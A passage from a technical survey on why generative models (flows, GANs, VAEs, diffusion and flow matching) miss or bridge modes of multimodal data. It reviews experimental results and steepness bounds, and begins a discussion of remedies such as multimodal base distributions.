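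The same paper tests the weights directly on a problem from particle physics. Two different values of an angle predict the same measured asymmetry in the decay of a B meson, so the distribution over the four unknown parameters has two modes, with practically no probability between them. Numerical integration gives their exact weights, 81.1% and 18.9%. The paper trained ten flows with a Gaussian base and kept the five with the best validation loss. These five covered both modes and gave the heavier one 82.4% on average, even though a built-in limit on the scale factors restricted how much each layer could stretch space.

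That error of 1.3 percentage points is small, but the five flows differed by only about 0.1 points. Someone without the exact answer would have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Amortized Inference* suggests that the flows share a bias because they share their training points, which are equivalent to about 9,500 independent samples. With that many samples, chance would typically shift the weight by about 0.4 points, so the shared points may not explain all of the error.

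### Transformer flows for images

For photographs there is no exact answer to compare with, so the nearest thing to a measure of coverage is recall, the share of real images that fall within the model's estimated support. *SimFlow* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *SRC-Flow* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) report recall for their own flows and for competing models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most image models have an optional setting called guidance, which strengthens the influence of the class label during sampling and usually makes the images more typical and less varied.

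| Model | Type | Precision / recall without guidance | Precision / recall with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFlow | Flow | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
| SimFlow with feature alignment | Flow | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.60 |
| SRC-Flow | Flow | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.61 |
| FARMER | Flow | not reported | 0.81 / 0.51 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
| DDT | Diffusion | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.65 |
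| RAE | Diffusion | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.67 |
| VAR | Autoregressive | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.60 |
| MAR | Autoregressive | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.62 |

Without guidance, the flows have a recall of 0.61 or 0.62, near the bottom of the 0.60 to 0.69 range for diffusion models that also work on compressed images. Invertibility does not obviously explain this, because VAR has even lower recall and generates images by choosing from a fixed set of discrete tokens, without a continuous map. Guidance also affects recall more than the type of model does. It lowers DiT's recall from 0.67 to 0.57 without changing the trained network, and that drop is larger than the gap between most of the flows and most of the diffusion models. Neither comparison lists recall for TARFlow or its successor, STARFlow.

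These scores provide little evidence about whether one invertible map can keep many modes apart, because every model in the table receives the class label as an input. A flow therefore uses a different map for each class, and no single map has to separate goldfish from lorries. The only modes a flow could lose here are within a class.

Variety can also disappear outside the flow. SimFlow and SRC-Flow generate a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into an image. Jiang and colleagues tested the compression alone by encoding real photographs, decoding them and running a classifier on the results. The classifier recognised 82.6% of the images when the code kept all 768 channels, 69.1% with the 32 channels of their final model, and 7.3% with 4 channels. A code with few channels can therefore blur the differences between similar kinds of image before the flow is even trained. Yet the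 model with 32 channels generated better images than the one with 768, because the flow had a simpler distribution to learn.

### Robot policies with two to sixteen right answers

Researchers can count missed modes directly in robot tasks where the modes are labelled. Datres and colleagues compared several types of policy on the four simulated navigation tasks described earlier. Each policy was trained on 1,000 demonstrations, divided evenly among the valid routes, and had to produce a complete 60-step route from one picture of the scene. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of attempts that succeeded. The second is coverage, here the share of valid routes that at least one successful attempt followed in a batch of 200. Both are averages over three training runs.

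| Policy | Circle (2 modes) | Sequential (4) | Corridor (16) | Radial (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| VAE | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.94 | 0.48 / 1.00 |
| VAE with discrete codes | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.94 | 0.52 / 0.99 |
| Flow matching | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| Diffusion | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.95 | 0.44 / 0.97 |

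Plain regression fails on every task because it outputs the average of the valid routes, which is not itself a valid route. The other policies reach nearly all the modes, even on the tasks with sixteen modes, where about half of their attempts fail.

A flow-matching model is invertible and a VAE decoder is not, but the two do about equally well on all four tasks. Both use a continuous map of limited steepness, which is enough to produce bridges between modes.

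Coverage can fall slightly below 1 even when the model has not missed a mode. On the corridor task, the diffusion policy succeeded in about 82 of 200 attempts. A route with a fifth of its proper share would have a 36% chance of not appearing among those 82 successes. Coverage also ignores failed attempts, so a route that the policy tries but always gets slightly wrong counts as missing.

The VAE with discrete codes is the clearest case of collapse in the table. It averaged 0.67 for both success and coverage on the four-mode task, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give, and Datres and colleagues report a complete collapse on that task. The same policy had the highest success rates on the tasks with sixteen modes, so the number of modes did not cause the failure.

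An ordinary VAE can lose modes if the weight $\beta$ in its training loss is too large. During training, an encoder receives the demonstrated route and passes a code to the decoder. The loss is the reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times a KL penalty, which grows with the information in the code. The code must carry $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats to identify one of four equally likely routes. On the four-mode task, the policy succeeded in 94% of attempts with $\beta = 0.01$, 73% with 0.02 and none with 0.04. With $\beta = 0.04$, the code carried no information and the decoder produced the average route.

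A large $\beta$ must have this effect because it limits the KL penalty. A model that ignores the code had a loss of 0.347 on this task, so a trained model with a lower loss can have a KL penalty of at most $0.347/\beta$ nats. Datres and colleagues calculate that getting the route right 90% of the time takes at least 0.951 nats, which requires $\beta$ to be at most 0.365. In practice the information vanished at about a ninth of that value, so this is only an upper limit. The decoder was the same network throughout and could represent all four routes, so the objective caused the information loss. ACT, a widely used robot policy of this type, has a default $\beta$ of 10, and Datres and colleagues expect it to produce policies with a single mode.

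How much this matters for robots depends on how often their data have several modes. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes by grouping actions that followed similar observations, ignoring groups with less than 2.5% of the probability. In five standard simulation benchmarks, the average was between 1.0 and 1.2 modes per situation. Plain regression was competitive on these benchmarks, so good results on them are not evidence of mode coverage.

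In a real-world surgical task, a robot had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a spot that it must not touch. The training data contained 45 demonstrations for each side. Regression aimed between the two sides and failed in all 20 trials. One VAE variant learned only one side and still succeeded in 85% of trials. A missing mode can therefore have little effect on the success rate, and becomes a problem only when something blocks the remaining option.

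### GANs, then and now

A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator is continuous but has no inverse, so if invertibility were the main cause of lost modes, GANs should lose fewer modes than flows.

The early counts show the opposite. Each Stacked MNIST image combines three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A digit classifier identifies the combination in each generated image. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz et al., 2016) found that an ordinary GAN reached about 31 combinations when its discriminator was a quarter of the size of the generator, and 628 when it was half the size. *VEEGAN* (Srivastava et al., 2017) counted 99 for DCGAN, a standard GAN for images, and 16 for ALI, a variant that also trains an encoder. *PacGAN* (Lin et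 al., 2018) then reached all 1,000 by letting the discriminator judge several images at once. This changed only the discriminator, so the generator had already been able to represent every mode.

Natural images have no such list of modes. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore estimated how many different images a GAN can produce, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. In the same way, if a model chooses evenly among $N$ images, a batch of $s$ contains a duplicate with probability of about

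$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}.$$

This reaches one half when $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, which Arora and Zhang round to $s^2$. They drew a batch, had a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

When DCGAN was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, a batch of 400 generated faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that it could produce about $400^2 = 160{,}000$ different faces, or 115,000 with the more exact factor, compared with more than 200,000 images in the training set. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the GAN had not simply memorised its data. ALI needed a batch of 1,000 to have the same chance of a duplicate, which suggests about a million different faces. ALI was thus more varied than DCGAN on faces but less varied on stacked MNIST, so a ranking on one dataset may not carry over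 to another.

On CIFAR-10, the same model's results differed greatly between classes. A batch of 50 was enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed a batch of 500. By the same rule, the GAN could produce about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday calculation assumes even sampling. If a single image had a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice 61% of the time, however varied the other images were. Arora and Zhang accept this, but reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of the model. A more serious limitation for detecting missing modes is that the test cannot distinguish a GAN that misses modes from one that covers every mode but draws each too narrowly, because both would produce many duplicates. The test also needs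 sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not get a clear result for VAEs because the faces were too blurred for a person to decide whether two were the same.

A side experiment by Arora and Zhang gives the most informative result about why modes are lost. They kept the generator fixed and made the discriminator larger. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits an earlier theoretical result that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that a generator produces only a limited number of images. Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude, but its result agrees with the counts of Metz and colleagues on stacked MNIST.

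Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured which types of object GANs leave out. They used a network to label each pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images as one of 336 types of object, then compared the area each type covered. A GAN trained on images of churches produced too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms left out many people, cushions, carpets and lamps. They also searched for the generator's closest match to particular real photographs. These matches usually omitted the missing object entirely and showed a plausible background in its place, so the omission wasn't visible from the generated images alone.

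The study summarised the differences as a distance between the object statistics of real and generated bedrooms, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The distance fell from 428 for WGAN-GP, a 2017 model, to 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two random sets of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so chance does not explain the larger gaps.

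Later measurements also show less collapse, at least for broad categories. Issenhuth and colleagues found that each of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes made up between 8.3% and 11.9% of the images generated by GANs trained on it. Zhao and colleagues list results for ImageNet at a higher resolution than in the table above. Recall is 0.29 for BigGAN-deep and 0.52 for StyleGAN-XL, both GANs from before 2023, compared with 0.57 for their own flow and 0.53 to 0.63 for the diffusion models. StyleGAN-XL is therefore close to the other types, while the older BigGAN-deep has the lowest recall and the highest precision, 0.88.

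### Language models lose variety without a map

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. It has no continuous map from noise to text, so the topological argument doesn't apply, but language models still lose variety when developers train them on human preferences.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answers to the same request differ in meaning. After preference training, the open model Tulu 3 kept about 24% of its base version's variety. Asking it for several answers with a probability for each raised the figure to about 67%, so much of the variety was still in the model. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tested 20 leading models and found that their answers varied less than those of human writers.

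Part of the reason is in the objective. Preference training commonly maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, training with $\beta = 0.1$ changes their probabilities to 88% and 12%, so a slight preference becomes a large imbalance even when training works perfectly. The model still matches its target distribution, but the objective has replaced the original target with a less varied one.

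### What a coverage score depends on

The number of missing modes depends on what counts as a mode. The GANs that Issenhuth and colleagues tested look balanced over ten classes, but a class such as "dog" contains many breeds and poses, and some of these could be missing even when the class totals are balanced. From the same bowel-grasping data, Datres and colleagues estimated 1.5 modes when looking 10 steps ahead and 2.3 when looking 30 steps ahead, because the routes to the two sides take time to separate.

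The choice of features matters as much. In the B meson problem, both modes predict the same value of the measured asymmetry, so a model with only one mode, or with any split between the two, would match the distribution of that quantity perfectly. The same can happen with images if a classifier's features are nearly equal for two kinds of picture. Arora and Zhang used differences between pixels to find similar faces, which worked because the faces were centred and aligned. On CIFAR-10, pixel differences were uninformative, so they used a classifier's features instead. The pixel labels used by Bau and colleagues can show that a lamp is missing, but they can't show that a particular style of lamp is missing.

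Another problem with recall is that even a perfect model scores below 1. Recall uses the third-nearest-neighbour balls described earlier, one around each of $n$ generated images. For a perfect model, a real image is another draw from the same distribution, so it lies in any given ball with probability $3/n$, and in three balls on average. If the number of balls containing a real image followed a Poisson distribution, 5% of real images would lie in none. In high-dimensional feature spaces, a few images tend to lie in very many balls and many others in none, so the share in none can be much larger than 5%. A recall of 0.61 therefore does not mean that a flow misses 39% of ImageNet.

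Outliers distort recall in the other direction. One strange generated image, far from all the others, has a huge ball that can cover many real images which the model never comes close to producing. As Issenhuth and colleagues explain, the coverage score from 2020 avoids this by drawing the balls around real images and counting how many contain a generated one. But it depends strongly on the number of samples. Suppose that the balls reach to the $k$-th nearest real neighbour, that there are $r$ generated images for every real one, and that the model gives some mode a fraction $\rho$ of its proper weight. A ball in that mode stays empty only if the $k$ nearest images to its centre are all real, so for large samples the expected coverage of the mode is

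$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+r\rho)^k}.$$

With $k = 5$ and equal numbers of real and generated images, a mode with the right weight scores 0.97, and a mode with a tenth of its proper weight scores 0.38. With ten times as many generated images, the underweighted mode also scores 0.97. Scores are comparable only when the sample sizes match, and the sizes often differ. *MIMFlow* (2026), another transformer flow for images, evaluates one of its baselines on 10,000 samples, while Jiang and colleagues use 50,000.

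### Is invertibility the cause?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether invertibility makes models miss modes. Such a test would train the same architecture with and without an inverse, on data with many known modes, and count the missed modes over many runs. The indirect evidence suggests that invertibility is at most a minor cause of missing modes in models trained on data. GANs, which need not be invertible, missed up to 98% of the modes of stacked MNIST and recovered all of them after a change to the discriminator. A VAE decoder kept either four routes or none, depending on one coefficient in its loss.

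Bridges, by contrast, appeared in likelihood-trained flows, flow matching and VAEs. We would expect this if bridges came from continuity and limited steepness, which all three share. Invertibility adds further constraints, but none of these experiments isolates their effect on how many modes a model covers.

There is also no reliable estimate of how often modes go missing in the case where one would be most useful, which is a flow trained by maximum likelihood on unlabelled, high-dimensional data with rare modes. The flows that kept all their modes were trained on data with at most three modes in at most four dimensions, and the training points reached every mode. The large image flows were trained on far more varied data, but they receive class labels, and their recall cannot be converted into a number of missing modes.

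## Do diffusion models, flow matching and one-step generators escape the limit?

Diffusion models and flow matching still need a steep generative map, but they build it by applying a fairly gentle network many times. A one-step generator lacks this advantage because it applies its network only once.

Both kinds of model produce a sample by moving a noise point along a velocity field $v_t(x)$ from time 0 (noise) to time 1 (data). In flow matching, the trainer draws a noise point $x_0$ and a data point $x_1$ independently, picks a random time $t$, and trains a network to predict $x_1 - x_0$ from the point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\,x_1$. Many such pairs pass through the same point in different directions, so the best prediction is their average,

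$$v_t(x) = \mathbb E[\,x_1 - x_0 \mid x_t = x\,].$$

A diffusion model learns the score at every noise level instead, and the scores determine a velocity field of the same kind.

### Many gentle steps make a steep map

As with the continuous flows described earlier, a velocity field with Lipschitz constant $K$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $e^{KT}$ over a time $T$. If the constant $K_t$ varies with time, the logarithm of a distance grows at a rate of at most $K_t$ at each moment. Adding this up gives Grönwall's inequality for the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the generative map:

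$$\log L \;\le\; \int_0^1 K_t\,dt .$$

The running example requires a steepness of 2,981, so its velocity field needs an accumulated steepness of at least 8. For modes 20 standard deviations apart, the map needs a steepness of about $5\times10^{21}$, but the velocity field needs an accumulated steepness of only 50.

For flow matching, the velocity field of the running example has an exact formula. It is steepest at the midpoint between the modes, where its slope is

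$$v_t'(0) = \frac{16\,t(1-t)}{s^4} + \frac{2t-1}{s^2}, \qquad s^2 = t^2 + (1-t)^2 .$$

This slope starts at −1, rises to about 16 halfway through, and falls to 1 at the end, so the network never has to represent a slope much above 16. The slope's integral over time is exactly 8.

Tam and colleagues state the inequality separately for each noise point $z$. The logarithm of the map's steepness at $z$ is at most the steepness of the velocity field accumulated along the path from $z$. At $z = 0.5$ the exact map has a slope of only 1.8, so the accumulated steepness must be at least about 0.6. Only paths that start close to the centre need the full 8.

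None of this removes the topological limit. A sampler that follows the velocity field without adding noise is a continuous flow, so running it backwards recovers the noise point. If the target is in two separate pieces, no flow with finite accumulated steepness can match it exactly. But the demand on the network grows only with the square of the distance between modes, while the steepness of the map grows with the exponential of that square.

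### Adding noise along the way

Many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the same starting point can end in either mode. This means there is no invertible map from the starting noise to the output, and the constraints on holes and knots that follow from invertibility don't apply.

The constraint on separate pieces still applies. With $N$ steps, the output is a continuous function of $N+1$ random draws, which together form one Gaussian in $N+1$ times as many dimensions. Salmona and colleagues treat diffusion models this way, and their steepness bound does not depend on the number of noise dimensions, so the larger map still needs a steepness of at least 2,981 to match the running example exactly.

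Noise also changes how errors in the velocity spread, as Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, explains. Without noise, an error can grow exponentially with the accumulated steepness. If the velocity is $8x$ and the learned version is $8x + 0.01$, the average output shifts by 3.7. With noise, a result called Girsanov's theorem gives a bound with no exponential factor. For noise of unit strength, an error of 0.01 throughout changes the probability of any event by at most 0.005. (Kunkel's formula bounds the total variation distance by the squared error, but the squared error should bound the square of that distance.)

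This comparison makes noise look more helpful than it is, because it measures distance in one case and probability in the other. In the example without noise, the outputs have a standard deviation of 2,981, so a shift of 3.7 changes probabilities by only 0.0005. Similarly, in the running example, a constant error of 0.01 in the flow-matching velocity moves only about 0.1% of the probability from one mode to the other, since the exponential growth affects only the few samples near the gap. Noise does add a guarantee that holds for every small error, including rapidly varying ones.

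### GANs, autoencoders and diffusion in 2022

Salmona and colleagues compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from two equal Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means at $-m$ and $m$. With $m = 10$, the VAE produced both modes but also many samples in the gap between them. The GAN left the gap nearly empty but missed parts of the target distribution. The diffusion model avoided both problems.

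The GAN's generator became much steeper than the VAE's decoder, which explains why the GAN left less probability between the modes. As $m$ grew, both networks fell far short of the steepness needed for an exact match. This was probably unavoidable, since $m = 10$ requires a steepness of $5\times10^{21}$. The diffusion model's network was less steep than the GAN's generator, yet the diffusion model left even less probability between the modes. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this is because the sampler applies the network many times.

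They also varied the GAN's steepness. With spectral normalization, a common technique that here kept the generator's Lipschitz constant below 1, the GAN concentrated on one mode. This cap favors dropping a mode, because a balanced model under it would have to put practically all its samples between −5 and 5, where the target has almost none. They then used a penalty to steer the steepness towards 5, 15 and 25. At these values, the isoperimetric bound requires a balanced model to put at least 68%, 26% and 16% of its samples in that interval, respectively. As the steepness rose, the GAN began to produce both modes, but its training also became less stable and more prone to mode collapse.

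Adding layers did not solve the problem. The VAE decoder's steepness grew only linearly with depth and roughly logarithmically with training time, and deeper GANs became unstable.

Salmona and colleagues ran a test in 784 dimensions, using 10,000 noisy copies each of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7. The GAN and the VAE failed to generate such noisy images. The diffusion model generated both kinds without a bridge between them, but in the wrong proportions. It also got the proportions wrong when they trained it on all the 3s and 7s in MNIST. The networks were small and the paper presents its results as histograms, so these results show the type of failure better than its size.

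### The velocity field near the data

As $t$ approaches 1, the noise in $x_t$ vanishes and the velocity field can become very steep. Kunkel's formula for its derivative shows why. For the straight paths used here it becomes

$$\nabla v_t(x) = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,I + \frac{t}{(1-t)^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_t = x),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the covariance measures how much the data points that could lie behind $x$ differ from one another. Inside a mode this covariance shrinks quickly, because $x$ soon determines $x_1$ almost completely. Halfway between two separate pieces, both remain possible until the end. If the target consists of just the two points −4 and 4, the covariance at the midpoint is always 16, and the slope there is already 14,390 at $t = 0.9$. The accumulated slope is infinite, as the topological argument requires.

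Targets in one piece are better behaved. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, considers densities of the form $e^{-u+a}$, where $u$ is strongly convex and $a$ varies at a limited rate. Their support is convex, so it can't have separate pieces. For these targets, the Lipschitz constant of the velocity field is at most

$$K_t \le \frac{C}{1-t},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the number of dimensions. No better dependence on time is possible in general. Earlier work had a bound proportional to $1/(1-t)^3$.

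Even the improved bound integrates to infinity as $t$ approaches 1, so on its own it doesn't limit the steepness of the map. But a Lipschitz constant counts contraction as well as stretching, so Stéphanovitch also bounds the stretching alone, and that bound integrates to a finite value. A large accumulated Lipschitz constant is not evidence of separated modes, as Kunkel's example of a uniform target between 0 and 1 shows. The target has a single mode, and an exact map to it needs a slope of only 0.4. Yet the velocity field's accumulated Lipschitz constant grows at least in proportion to $\log(1/\sigma_{\min})$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the final noise level, so it increases without limit as the noise vanishes.

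The running example belongs to Stéphanovitch's class, because up to a constant its log density is

$$-\tfrac12 x^2 + \log\cosh(4x),$$

and the second term never has a slope above 4. The theorem guarantees that the steepness is finite and does not grow with dimension, but it can still be enormous for modes that are far apart.

The result means that sampling steps should get shorter near the data. Stéphanovitch proves that if the step sizes are suitable and sampling stops early, the Wasserstein error from taking $N$ steps in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt d/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Errors in the learned velocity add to this.

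### Samples between the modes

Trained diffusion models still place a little probability between modes. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on 50,000 samples from three Gaussians with means at 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples, some of which fell between neighbouring modes, where the target has practically no probability and the training data had no points.

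Neighbouring modes here are 20 standard deviations apart, as in Salmona and colleagues' test with $m = 10$, and the number of training samples is also the same. The two results are compatible because a bridge too faint to notice in an ordinary histogram can show up among 100 million samples on a logarithmic scale.

Aithal and colleagues traced the bridges to the learned score. At low noise levels, the true score changes almost abruptly halfway between two modes, but the network learned a smoother change. The difference was clearest at about the 20 lowest of the 1,000 noise levels. Bridges became fainter with more training data and with more sampling steps.

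They also became fainter when the third mode moved from 3 to 4, whereas a fixed cap on the map's steepness would make them stronger. This may be because the true score makes a larger jump between modes that are further apart. If the network spreads every jump over about the same distance, its score is steeper across the wider gap and pushes samples out of the gap faster.

In a grid of 25 Gaussians, bridges formed only between nearest neighbours. Aithal and colleagues argue that the same mechanism produces hands with extra fingers, and they found such hands in the output of a model trained on 5,000 photographs of normal hands. Their explanation is plausible but harder to establish, because nobody has a list of the modes of hand photographs or knows how empty the gaps between them are. In all these experiments, the models produce the modes but also form bridges between them.

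Flow matching has the same weakness. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* trained models to infer $x$ from a noisy value of $x/2 + 0.7\sin(5x)$. Several separate values of $x$ can produce the same observation. Even with 10,000 training samples, flow matching still placed visible probability mass between the possible answers.

### The weights of separated modes

Scores are insensitive to mode weights, as described earlier, which may explain the wrong proportions of 3s and 7s. Salmona and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wenliang and Kanagawa on this insensitivity.

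In the running example, changing the weights from 50/50 to 90/10 changes the score by a mean square of only 0.0011, averaged over the original target, while the mean square of the score itself is about 1. An imperfect network could easily miss the difference. If a diffusion process moves the means from ±4 to ±2 while keeping each Gaussian's variance at 1, the same change of weights changes the score by a mean square of 0.20, about 180 times as much. A diffusion model can therefore learn the weights from the intermediate noise levels, which fits the report of accurate learned weights mentioned earlier.

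This does not guarantee correct weights. Without added noise, a path rarely moves from one mode to another once the modes have separated, so errors at the intermediate levels remain in the final samples. That could explain the wrong proportions in Salmona and colleagues' experiments, although they did not test this explanation.

*Multimodal Scientific Learning* uses the problem of weights as an argument for mixture density networks, an older type of model. Given an input $x$, such a network outputs the weights, means and covariances of a fixed number of Gaussians:

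$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\, \mu_k(x), \Sigma_k(x)\big).$$

To sample, the model first picks one of the Gaussians at random, so it does not need a continuous map that spans several modes. The weights $\alpha_k$ appear directly in the likelihood, and a single training example from a rare mode can immediately raise that mode's weight.

In one experiment, the models had to predict the path of a system governed by $dx/dt = r + x^2$ from its starting point, without knowing $r$. Depending on $r$, the path either converges or grows without bound. With 50 training samples, the mixture network had an average negative log-likelihood of 85.6 on test data, compared with 691.2 for flow matching (lower is better). With 10,000 samples, the two scores were about equal.

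Both models produced both kinds of path, so the experiment is evidence about accuracy with little data, not about missing modes. The experiment also suits the mixture network, because the answers form a few simple clusters. The paper recommends such networks for outputs of up to about 20 dimensions and says that scaling them to large, unstructured problems remains difficult. Its theoretical argument is weaker than its experiments, because it cites a result that score matching needs very many samples when modes are well separated, but diffusion models and flow matching are also trained at noise levels where the modes overlap.

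### Why fewer steps mean a gentler map

A sampler with $n$ equal steps moves each point by $v/n$ at a time. If the velocity field's Lipschitz constant is at most $K$, one step stretches distances by at most $1 + K/n$. Regmi and Li (2026), in *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion*, derive the bound for all $n$ steps:

$$L \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{K}{n}\right)^{n} \;\le\; e^{K}.$$

The second column below applies this bound to the running example with $K = 8$. The third gives the smallest $K$ for which the bound allows a total steepness of 2,981. The last gives the steepness after $n$ equal steps through the exact flow-matching field.

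| Steps | Largest total steepness if $K = 8$ | Least $K$ for an exact match | Steepness with the exact field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2,980 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 107 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 26 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 14 | 130 |
| 16 | 657 | 10 | 399 |
| 128 | 2,345 | 8.3 | 2,100 |
| No limit | 2,981 | 8 | 2,981 |

The third column shows that most of the benefit comes from the first few extra steps. The network needs a velocity steepness of 2,980 with one step and 26 with four.

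The zero in the last column means every sample lands on the same point. At time 0 the noise is independent of the data point, so the flow-matching velocity is the mean of the data minus the current position, and one full step moves every point to the mean. With two steps, the total steepness of 4.5 means at least 18% of the samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with 0.135% of the target distribution.

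Designers therefore train networks to make long jumps directly, so that they can generate images in a few steps. Regmi and Li trained such a network on photographs of faces. They scored it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a classifier (lower is better). Their best version scored 8.1 with four steps, 9.2 with two and 14.6 with one. Ordinary flow matching scored 62.8, 112.1 and 321.2 at the same step counts.

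They also found that a loss requiring the jumps to follow the many-step model more closely improved the four-step results but worsened the two-step and one-step results. They attribute this to fewer steps allowing less total steepness. But their bound holds $K$ fixed as the number of steps changes, and a network trained for long jumps can learn a larger $K$. They measured neither the steepness nor the number of modes, and they leave testing their explanation to future work.

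### Straight paths need informed pairs

One step would be exact if every path were a straight line travelled at constant speed. The lines that flow matching draws between noise and data are straight, but averaging their directions usually gives curved paths. Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026), in *One-Shot Generative Flows*, asked whether a different choice of random curves between independently drawn noise and data points could make the averaged paths straight. For a Gaussian base and a Gaussian target, it can. If the modes are well separated, they prove that it cannot in three cases, each of which requires a velocity field with a finite Lipschitz constant:

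- On a line, when the base and the target are the same distribution and its support is in two pieces.
- In any number of dimensions, when the base and the target are again the same and the two pieces have different probabilities.
- On a line, when the base is a standard Gaussian or another distribution with a positive, well-behaved density, and the target has nearly all its probability in two separate intervals. Here the random curves must also not fluctuate too wildly.

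The proof of the first case is by contradiction. Because the velocity field is Lipschitz, the straight paths of the flow cannot cross. Those that start in one piece stay there, and part of the gap is always empty. At every moment, the random curves have the same distribution of positions as the flow, so they never enter that part of the gap either. But the two ends of each curve are independent, so if each piece holds half of the probability, half of the curves start in one piece and end in the other. Because these curves are continuous, they must cross the gap.

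These theorems rule out a way of training, but a straight flow can still exist. In the running example, the exact monotone map $g$ never reverses the order of two points, so the straight lines from each $z$ to $g(z)$ don't cross, and one step along them is exact. The initial velocity is $g(z) - z$, which has a maximum slope of 2,980, as in the table. To pair each noise point with the right data point for training, the designer would have to know the map or estimate it first. Methods that pair noise and data by optimal transport try to do this approximately. For a Gaussian base in more than one dimension, Tsimpos and colleagues leave open whether independent pairs can give straight paths to a target with nearly separate modes.

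### A one-step map that jumps

The remaining option is to give up continuity. Fall and colleagues train a network $f$ that outputs a single number and generate a sample in one step by

$$g(z) = z + 2\,\nabla f(z).$$

The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero. The graph of $f$ is therefore continuous but has kinks, and its gradient jumps at each kink. For example, $f(z) = 2|z|$ needs only two ReLUs and gives $g(z) = z + 4$ for positive $z$ and $z - 4$ for negative $z$, so half of the Gaussian goes to each side and nothing lands between −4 and 4. Each mode is half a Gaussian, since this map moves pieces of the noise without changing their shape. A larger network can cut the noise into more pieces and arrange them better.

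The training loss comes from optimal transport:

$$\mathbb E_{x_0}\big[f(x_0)\big] \;-\; \mathbb E_{x_1}\Big[\min_y \Big\{ f(y) + \tfrac14\|x_1 - y\|^2 \Big\}\Big].$$

Computing the minimum means finding, for each data point $x_1$, the noise point $y$ that should produce it. The optimal $f$ gives the optimal transport map even though training draws noise and data independently. The method requires a search for every data point in every training step.

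On a ring of eight Gaussians, the method separated all the modes in one step. Its discrepancy from the data was 0.070, almost the same as the 0.067 between two samples of real data. Four competing methods failed with one step. Ordinary flow matching sent its samples to the centre, and three methods based on optimal transport left bridges between the modes. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the method's one-step FID was 31.3, compared with 350.6 for flow matching and 231.5 for flow matching with optimal-transport pairs. The separation of the eight Gaussians may not carry over to images, because the network for photographs had a different architecture, which is not piecewise linear, and FID does not count modes.

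The map also loses the invertibility that defines a normalizing flow, because it can send several noise points to the same output. This limits its use for computing exact densities.

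## Which changes recover missing modes, and what do they cost?

Some remedies change the generative map so that it no longer has to be a single steep, invertible function. Others keep the map and change the training, usually by supplying samples from modes that the flow has lost. A remedy's success also helps explain why the modes were missing. If a new map recovers them under the old training, limited expressivity was part of the cause. The original map could already represent them if changing only the training is enough to recover them.

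### A base distribution with several modes

A flow can be less steep if its base distribution already has separate modes. In the running example, where the target has modes at −4 and 4, a flow whose base has the same two modes needs only the identity map. With base modes at −2 and 2, the flow needs a maximum slope of 403, compared with 2,981 for a Gaussian base.

The weights of the clumps matter as much as their positions. If the target splits its probability 90/10 and the base splits it 50/50, with modes in the right places, the exact monotone map must carry 40% of the probability across the gap. Its slope reaches about 1,800, not far below the 2,280 that a Gaussian base would need. A mixture base therefore reduces the slope only a little unless training also finds the weights. The designer has to choose the number of clumps in advance.

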